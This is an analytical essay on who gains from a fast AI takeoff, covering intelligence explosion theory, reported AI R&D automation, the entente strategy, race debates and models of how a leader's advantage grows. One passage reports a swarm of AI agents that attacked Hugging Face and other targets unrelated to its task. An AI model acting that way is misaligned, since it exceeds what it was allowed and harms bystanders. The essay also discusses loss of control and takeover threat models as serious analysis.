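# Who gains from a fast AI takeoff, and whether rising capability favours particular values

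## What a fast takeoff is and what it means to benefit from one

A fast takeoff is a rise in artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within months or a few years, too quickly for governments and other institutions to adapt. It would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Most people who take the possibility seriously expect it to come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and the improved systems then do that research faster. One company or state would probably hold most of the new capability at first. This might help people with good intentions, or it might mostly reward whoever was already powerful or willing to take risks. That question is separate from whether a takeoff will happen.

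An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its controllers intend, whether or not their intentions are good. A dictator's system is aligned if it tries to do what the dictator intends. If a superintelligence were badly misaligned, perhaps no human group would gain anything, so people who write about who benefits mostly assume that alignment works and ask what happens next.

A lead is how far one actor's AI is ahead of a rival's. People usually state it as a delay. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts its distance from the large Chinese developers at six to 12 months, as Dima reported in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (2026). A lead can also be a ratio of capability, and the same delay can amount to very different ratios. If capability doubles every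 six months, a six-month lead means a system twice as capable. If it doubles every month, the same six months means a factor of 64. (Capability has no agreed unit, so any such ratio is rough.)

### The idea since 1965

I. J. Good, a British statistician, set out the argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the name "Singularity" in a 1993 essay. He thought AI would pass rapidly from human level to superintelligence with goals of its own, and that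 humans would either be destroyed or be served by enormously capable machines.

The question of who would own the machine became prominent in 2008, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. The LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* describes the kind of mechanism he had in mind. A system near human level uses a large stock of computing power to consider hundreds of alternative decision algorithms and computing structures, and abruptly becomes superintelligent. Hanson replied that useful innovations are mostly small and numerous, and that they spread through trade and imitation. He expected many developers to advance together, as farms and factories had done in earlier accelerations of growth. Yudkowsky discussed local and distributed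 explosions again in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and called the subject as a whole an open problem.

Who benefits depends a good deal on which of them was right. If one project gets far ahead of the others, the outcome depends heavily on the character of the few people who run it. If many advance together, it depends more on how money, chips and legal power are already distributed, and on the terms on which the developers compete.

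Speed causes trouble in either case. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If the twentieth century had run ten times faster, they note, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Human thought and legislative schedules do not speed up with technology, so whoever holds power when the acceleration begins may face few effective checks until it ends.

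### How much of AI research was automated by late 2026

Good's loop was partly operating by late 2026, if the laboratories' own figures are right. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, said Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. The company also said that it increasingly used Claude to run experiments, generate and process training data, automate evaluations and safety audits, and review code. Each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Code volume measures activity, so this increase does not mean that engineers made 45 times as much progress.

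In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The share had been under 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI aims to have a comparable system, an AI researcher, by March 2028.

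Public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes. On CORE-Bench, for example, AI systems reproduced the results of published papers about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. Measuring their effect on AI development requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects that this evidence depends almost wholly on patchy, voluntary releases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more regular measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital.

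The fullest outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's index of test scores, the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was also "about double", though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable doubt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives some of METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth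 from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

A doubling in the overall pace of AI progress would imply a much larger speed-up in researchers' own work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from larger training runs, whose growth had not accelerated, so better methods must have arrived perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, which is four to nine times, and closer to ten once researchers have used up the easier ideas. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR regards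 the polls as very weak evidence, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

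Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra reads it, progress must reach twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. On 9 November, the company said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). This is not a closed loop. Staff told METR that AI served mainly as a research assistant, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the essay, points out that nobody outside the company can verify the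 training delay Amodei announced in it. Outsiders also cannot verify a large part of the company's figures on automation.

### Three meanings of "benefit"

Suppose the world produces 100 units of output and one group receives half of them. AI then raises output 100-fold, to 10,000 units, while the group's share falls from 50% to 5%. The group now receives 500 units instead of 50, so it is ten times richer despite its smaller share. Everyone else goes from 50 units to 9,500.

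In absolute terms the group has clearly benefited, because it can buy far more medicine, housing and leisure than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse mean gains of this kind when they write of material abundance that today's billionaires would envy. Most people would gladly accept the trade if only absolute gains counted.

A group's share matters whenever people compete for something in fixed supply, such as land in a particular city. It also matters for military strength, because an army is strong or weak only in comparison with other armies. Before the change, our group could match everyone else's combined bids. Afterwards, the others can outbid it 19 to one, so its members may lose every contest they enter even if they live longer and better.

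Neither the 500 units nor the 5% share determines how much say the group has over the future. The group might keep a constitutional veto over large decisions, in which case its small share does it limited harm. Or it might live on a generous allowance that the others can cancel at any time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists among its dangers a takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence, and such rulers could easily make their subjects rich. A say matters most if the outcome is permanent. Writers on the subject use the term "lock-in" for a state in which a set of values or rulers can no longer be displaced.

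People who promise that everybody will gain from AI and people who fear a fast takeoff can both be right about the same future, because the first group is often thinking of absolute wealth and the second is often thinking of how wealth or decision-making power is divided.

### Good intentions, good values and good results

The hope that good people will win conflates good intentions, good values and good results. An actor has good intentions if it sincerely tries to do right by others, and good values if its goals are worth achieving. Either can lead to good results, but good results can also occur without them. The head of a laboratory may want to help everyone, but hurry to stay ahead of a careless rival and release a system that hurts people. An inquisitor who burned heretics to save their souls may have had good intentions but bad values. A company that cares only about profit may produce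 a vaccine that saves a million lives.

An aligned superintelligence would help its holder achieve what they intend with fewer mistakes, but it would not automatically improve the holder's values. The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. If it is correct, greater intelligence alone would not improve those values either.

People also disagree about which values are good. A libertarian and a socialist could disagree about whether the world of 10,000 units was a success. Philosophers dispute whether it is good to create additional happy people or only to make existing people happy. A takeoff would add disputes with little precedent, such as what rights digital beings should have and who should own resources in space. One can still ask whether rapid progress in AI would strengthen or weaken a given set of values without deciding whether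 those values are good.

### Satiable and insatiable values

A value is satiable if a modest quantity of resources fulfils it and more adds little. The desire for a secure home, good health and time with family is roughly satiable, because one person can only eat so much and live in so many houses. So is a community's desire to keep its language alive. A value is insatiable if each further unit of resources counts about as much as the last. This happens when the value concerns a total, because more resources can always produce more of what is valued. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, or growth for its own sake, could find a use for every star in the galaxy.

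Suppose the group in the earlier example, whose holdings grow from 50 units to 500, is satiable and needs only 200. Its satisfaction with *x* units is *x*/200, up to a maximum of 1, so its satisfaction rises from a quarter to complete. Keeping its old share would have given it 5,000 units but made it no more satisfied. If the group is instead insatiable and values *x* units at *x*, it still gains, but by its own standards it misses nine tenths of what its old share would have given it.

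The two groups would also gamble differently. Suppose each could trade its certain 500 units for a one-in-five chance of controlling all 10,000, with nothing if it loses. The insatiable group would accept, because the expected 2,000 units exceed 500. The satiable group would refuse, because it would be trading certain satisfaction for a 20% chance of it. So an actor with insatiable values can have reason to risk everything for control when a satisfied actor has none. The same difference makes bargains possible, since 2% of output would fully satisfy the satiable group and leave 98% for the other, provided that both keep to the deal.

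Much altruism is insatiable, so insatiable values need not be selfish, and some cruelty takes few resources. Satiable values can also be hard to satisfy, because some require few resources but make large demands on other people. Someone may want nobody anywhere to be tortured, or want everyone to follow one faith. A group with such values could not secure either aim with 500 units while people who disagree hold the other 9,500. However rich the group became, it would need some power over what the others do.

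## Why optimistic writers expect well-meaning actors to win, and what critics answer

Optimists about a fast takeoff rely on two arguments and often mix them. The abundance argument is that AI will become so cheap that almost everyone benefits, whoever builds it. The good-leader argument is that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain great power over everyone else, so a well-meaning actor should build it first.

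The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his optimism on abundance. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he projected that computation would keep getting cheaper, and predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and a merger of human and machine minds by about 2045. He answers worries about inequality by arguing that new technologies start out expensive and work badly, but become cheap by the time they work well. Mobile phones followed roughly this path.

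Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, expects markets to spread the gains from AI. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2% of the value their innovations create, while the rest goes to society, largely through lower prices. But Nordhaus's figure is an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century, when competitors could usually copy an invention eventually. It may not hold for a technology whose best version only one company can make.

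Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also promises abundance, but he does not treat it as automatic. In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) he wrote that the takeoff had begun and that intelligence would become extremely cheap. He proposed solving alignment first, then making superintelligence widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. The second step depends on deliberate choices, including OpenAI's.

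Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relies almost entirely on well-meaning actors being in the lead. In "Situational Awareness" (2024) he argued that superintelligence would give whoever held it a decisive military advantage, and that the United States and its allies must therefore reach it before China. He wanted them to be a year or two ahead so that they could spend some of that time on safety.

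Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses both arguments. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggested that AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years, cure most diseases and help poor countries catch up, though he thought a fair distribution would take deliberate effort. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to advance democracy and peace as it would advance health, so democracies would have to secure that result themselves. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* describes the possible outcome as the long-term hegemony of Western democracies.

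### What has to be true for a good leader to be enough

Supporters of the good-leader argument rarely list its conditions together. There are seven:

1. A well-meaning actor leads when the takeoff begins. If a dictatorship leads, the same reasoning implies that the dictatorship wins.
2. The lead lasts long enough to matter. A rival who steals the leader's model within a few weeks has the same capability.
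3. The lead gives power over rivals. Better AI may be of limited use against a state that has nuclear weapons or owns factories the leader depends on.
4. The AI obeys. Otherwise the leader has built something that nobody controls.
5. Power inside the leading state or company stays accountable. If one official alone commands the AI, the good intentions of everybody else who worked for victory may not matter.
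6. The leader's intentions survive both the race and the victory. A careful company may cut its safety tests to stay ahead, and a government that took emergency powers may keep finding reasons not to return them.
7. The leader shares the gains. A government could enrich its own citizens and leave other countries with nothing.

The argument fails if any one of its seven conditions fails. A group of democracies could be two years ahead, with an AI that obeys perfectly and that no rival can resist, but the head of one intelligence agency could have secretly arranged for the AI to take orders only from him. The other six conditions may all have held until then, and they would only strengthen his position.

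The same structure limits how confident anyone should be. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all seven holding would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. At 80% each, it would be 21%. If six were certain and one had a 10% chance, the chance of all seven would also be 10%. These numbers are only illustrations, and good conditions may well occur together, since a government that answers to its voters is probably more likely to share.

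The outcome could still be good even if an optimist's argument fails. If the leading developer loses its lead, for example, many developers might compete and prices might fall, as Kurzweil and Andreessen expect. But for people to benefit from this abundance, they need money to buy the cheap goods, and the AI's owners need some reason to keep selling to them.

The harder problem for the good-leader argument is that securing one condition can undermine another. Hurrying helps an actor lead but leaves less time to make the AI obey. Secrecy makes the leader's technology harder to steal, but it also hides the leader's actions from courts, journalists and voters. Most of the disputes below are about these trade-offs.

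### The entente strategy

Amodei's 2024 essay contains the best-known plan for making a good leader win. He called this four-step plan the entente strategy, a name that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, also uses.

A coalition of democracies begins by securing its supply chain and quickly scaling up its AI. It also blocks or delays its adversaries' access to the chips and manufacturing equipment they would need to keep up, though its lead would only need to be temporary.

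The coalition then uses its AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. It also offers a carrot, a share in the benefits of powerful AI, to more and more countries if they support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries access to civil nuclear technology.

As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they are better off taking the same deal, giving up the competition in exchange for the benefits. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious competitor.

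The plan depends on all seven conditions, and its last step is perhaps the weakest. An adversary that stops competing gives up the means to punish the coalition for breaking its promises. The Chinese government would have to trust the coalition's present leaders and all their successors. Giving adversaries something they could keep, such as their own chips or a veto over some decisions, could reduce the problem, but each concession would also reduce the coalition's superiority.

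The plan also gives most of the world no say in the rules. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, its governance must extend beyond the coalition. The institute wants a United Nations process on verification, with a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. That would be fairer but slow, and Amodei's plan assumes there is little time.

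### Tegmark's suicide race and the reply

Max Tegmark disputes the fourth condition in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017. His criticism concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans.

Tegmark argues that if the West follows the entente strategy, China will almost certainly race as well, and both will cut corners on safety. He thinks humanity is closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever finishes first will probably have built a system that nobody controls. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

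He anticipates the answer that some company may have a secret method of controlling AI. He replies that such a company would have every reason to publish the method, since even a company that loses the race is better off if the winner's AI is under control. This argument is good if the method is purely protective, but weaker if the method would also make a rival's products more useful, because publishing it could then make the company lose the race.

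Tegmark's alternative is to go ahead at full speed with "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with particular goals such as finding drugs or preventing road deaths. Each country would require developers to give quantitative safety guarantees before deploying AGI, much as regulators require failure rates for jet engines. For potentially uncontrollable systems, the rules would cover development too. He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow. He thinks both would become far richer, and would gain more this way than either could by dominating the other.

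This depends on both governments sharing Tegmark's view of the danger. If Beijing thought it could control AGI, it would have a reason to build it while Washington waited. Tegmark quotes the line "the only winning move is not to play" from the film *WarGames*. A reader commenting on his essay replies that the winning move is agreement, and adds that treaty-making has fared badly on nuclear weapons and the climate.

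Supporters of the race reply that falling behind would also be dangerous. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how the Chinese government uses AI to watch and repress its own people, and how Chinese companies sell surveillance technology abroad. He argues that democracies need to lead to shape how the world uses AI. But like Tegmark, he warns that competition could tempt countries to field unsafe systems.

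In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that AI would remove a limit on autocracies, which currently need people to carry out their orders, some of whom refuse. A country without comparable AI would also have little defence against one that had it, a contest he likens to a war between humans and mice. He warns that even a balance of power might leave several autocracies that their own people could never overthrow.

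Much of the disagreement therefore depends on two estimates: how likely racing is to end in loss of control, and how likely holding back is to end in permanent dictatorship. Suppose somebody thinks that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control and a 5% risk of dictatorship, while holding back carries risks of 5% and 50%. If both outcomes are equally bad, racing is much safer, with a total risk of 20% against 55%. Somebody who puts the risks of racing at 70% and 5%, and those of holding back at 30% and 15%, should hold back, because the totals are then 75% and 45%. In another comment on Tegmark's essay, a reader identifies the same crux and guesses that Amodei puts the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody intervenes, at 50–75%, well above his estimate of catastrophe from AI itself.

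Neither calculation covers a verified agreement in which both sides slow down, which might be the safest choice for both people in the example if it were possible. The two outcomes are also not obviously equal, because people under a dictatorship are still alive and might one day be free.

### How the race argument entered American policy

The idea of an AI race with China reached Washington years before the entente strategy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was found to have obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restrictions on facial recognition and similar technologies would make America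 fall behind its Chinese competitors. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, urged technology companies to work with the military for similar reasons. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

AGI then became the goal. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, as GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* recounts. On 6 January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in The Wall Street Journal. They told the incoming administration that it could establish a historic advantage for "the U.S. and the free world". The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington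 Post telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". On 23 January Trump signed an order making it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance".

Earlier that week, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled the best American ones. Trump called it a "wake-up call", as Turkel notes in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*. The White House later named its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

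Transformer reports that companies have used the goal of winning the AI race to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. People also use it to argue both for and against selling advanced chips to China. Amodei thinks the sales would throw away America's most important advantage, and compares them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Supporters say the sales help America win by spreading its technology. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

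It is also unclear how far ahead a leader must be before it can slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead America needed, and nobody had a clear answer. She inferred from their policies that they wanted the largest lead possible. Tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet Americans continue to describe China as catching up. If the required lead always grows, the promise that a leader will use part of it for safety means very little.

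The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces part of the problem to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will use it for strategic gain and win outright. A government that believes this has a reason to race even if its rival's intentions are modest. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. If Chinese officials believe the same of an American lead, each side's statements will confirm the other's fears.

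### How Amodei's position changed

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still supported the coalition of democracies but had much more doubt about its accountability, the fifth condition. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, followed by democracies, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies. He feared that a democratic government could get round the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and spies on its own citizens, because AI tools need so few people to operate them. He proposed that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries.

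Amodei also doubted that the gains would be shared. At its peak, John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, which would be $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had about $700 billion, before AI had produced most of its economic effects. Amodei called for progressive taxation and warned of a concentration of wealth that "will break society".

His position on speed hardly changed. He wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build it nearly as fast and authoritarian states would carry on regardless. He could imagine a "slight moderation", in which export controls would hold China back for a few years and democracies could use some of that time to build AI more carefully. In June he returned to the coalition in another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads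 like a Cold War playbook* summarises this version of the coalition as one that shares supply chains among members and denies access to adversaries.

By September, Amodei (2026) wanted a general slowdown, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Both reasons concern the fourth condition, whether the AI obeys.

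He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought the newer models were worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work on-site with employee-level access, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

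Amodei kept the entente strategy. In his view, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so they should keep that lead as large as possible. The New Indian Express describes an unresolved tension between asking America to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. The two aims are compatible if other measures slow China as well. If America is six months ahead, delays its own progress by four months and delays China's by three, it is still five months ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would itself slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. It is unclear whether Chinese officials would negotiate while America was trying to hold them back. The state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", as Alberto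 Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026).

Altman and Musk supported the call for pacing, but Trump rejected it, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins." In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also explained that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means setting an example that rivals copy, for instance because job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic for its safety practices. He denied that it means building safe AI before others build the unsafe kind.

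Amodei admits that this works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore pushes others to race to superintelligence as well as to better practices. He considers the practices at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks this is a poor trade. The trade would be better if the practices spread faster than capability, but Amodei's evidence, mostly from recruitment, does not settle whether they do.

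### Whether a writer's interests refute the argument

James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, argues more generally in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that technology's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. This story benefits the prophets because, if nobody can stop the technology, the public can only choose who builds it, and they are the obvious candidates.

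Amodei's own essays give this charge some support. In January he wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, and that slowing it substantially was untenable. Eight months later he asked the industry to slow down. Since the physical constraints had not changed, his earlier claim must have been partly a forecast of what companies and governments would agree to. Such forecasts can be self-fulfilling, because people who believe restraint is impossible will not attempt it. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable. Still, Amodei could be right that no one can stop AI altogether, and Trump's response to the September essay suggests that even slowing it is hard.

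The interests are real. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing everyone down. A slowdown could protect Anthropic from competitors. But when Amodei argued for speed, critics could just as easily say that speed was good for business. If the same motive explains both recommendations, critics cannot use it to show which is wrong. Tegmark also has commitments, since he heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in 2023, and they do not refute his argument either.

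A writer's interests matter more when readers can't check a claim themselves. Anyone can test how far Chinese models trail American ones, so it makes little difference who reports the gap. It is much harder to check a company's claim that it can build superintelligence safely, or that it would stop if it came to believe otherwise. On those points, it makes sense to give more weight to people with less to gain. Tegmark recommends academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and employees who risk their stock options by speaking out. Embedded evaluators could also check some of the companies' claims about whether their AI obeys, but not what a company or government would do with its power after winning.

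## Whether the leader's advantage grows or shrinks

A good leader needs a lead that lasts. Fast progress could widen the lead, because the leader has the best AI for building the next one. It could also help followers, who can sometimes copy in weeks what took the leader months to discover. This section starts with the simpler case of two developers who cannot copy each other, then adds copying.

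### Two developers who cannot copy each other

Let *A* be a developer's AI capability, and suppose that its AI does all the research. Progress then follows the equation

dA/dt = A^φ

where dA/dt is the speed at which capability rises and φ (phi) measures how much existing capability helps to produce more. Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as capability rises, so the leader grows more slowly than the follower in percentage terms and the ratio between them shrinks. If φ is exactly 1, both grow at the same percentage rate and the ratio stays constant. If φ is above 1, the leader grows faster and the ratio rises.

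Suppose the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1.0. With φ = 2, the solution of the equation is A₀/(1 − A₀t), where A₀ is the starting value and *t* is time. At t = 0.9 the leader stands at 1.1/0.01, which is 110, and the follower at 1/0.1, which is 10. A 10% lead has become 11-fold. The outcome is very sensitive to φ, as one can see by stopping each race when the follower reaches 10:

| φ | Time when the follower reaches 10 | Leader's capability at that time | Ratio |
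|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 11 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 110 | 11 |

The delay between the two developers, unlike the ratio, never changes. With φ = 2, the follower reaches the leader's starting level of 1.1 at t = 0.091 and reaches 110 at t = 0.991, also 0.091 after the leader. The delay is constant for every value of φ because both developers move along the same curve and one started later. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, illustrates this with cyclists. A rider who is 30 seconds ahead on the flat is still 30 seconds ahead going downhill, but the distance between the riders grows because both are going faster.

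If a follower is four months behind, the leader is 2 times as capable when capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable when it doubles every month. If the doubling time fell from four months to one, the follower would have to cut its delay to one month to stay within a factor of 2.

The equation with φ = 2 also gives the leader infinite capability at about t = 0.91, so something must stop the growth before then. Suppose a physical limit stops it at 110. The leader reaches that limit with an 11-fold advantage, and the follower catches up 0.091 time units later. Whether the gap matters depends on what the leader can do before the follower catches up.

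Diminishing returns erode a head start but not an advantage in computing power. If one developer has twice as many chips and so progresses twice as fast at any given level of capability, then with φ = 0.5 its capability tends towards four times its rival's, whoever started ahead.

### What research on AI progress implies about φ

The value of φ depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) by asking what would happen if AI could do every part of AI research but the stock of chips stopped growing, so all further progress had to come from better software.

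One example starts with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and each later one is quicker if the number of papers needed keeps growing at the same rate. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before.

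Eth and Davidson summarise this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Because monthly research is proportional to capability, the exponent in the equation above is φ = 2 − 1/r. An *r* of 1 gives a φ of 1. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If *r* is 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, so if the first takes a month, the next two take 19 days and 12 days. In this model φ approaches 2 only as *r* becomes very large, so the 11-fold example is an extreme case.

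Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing the speed of past software progress with the growth in the number of researchers. The best data come from image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI found an *r* of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. These figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson think that new capabilities might double *r*, and that techniques applied after the main training run might double it again, so they put it at roughly 1 to 4.

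Then they lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, which may have caused some of it. That range corresponds to a φ anywhere from 0 to 1.5, so a lead could fade almost completely or widen. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a narrower range from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* in three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9. These give a φ of about 1.2 to 1.5. But Ho and Whitfill themselves put little trust in such numbers. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models misspecified.

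Even if φ starts above 1, it must eventually fall, because a fixed stock of chips can only support so much intelligence. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how much progress would happen before then. They think there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If three years were compressed into one, a developer six months behind could briefly trail by what used to be 18 months of work or more.

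### Whether computing power limits the leader

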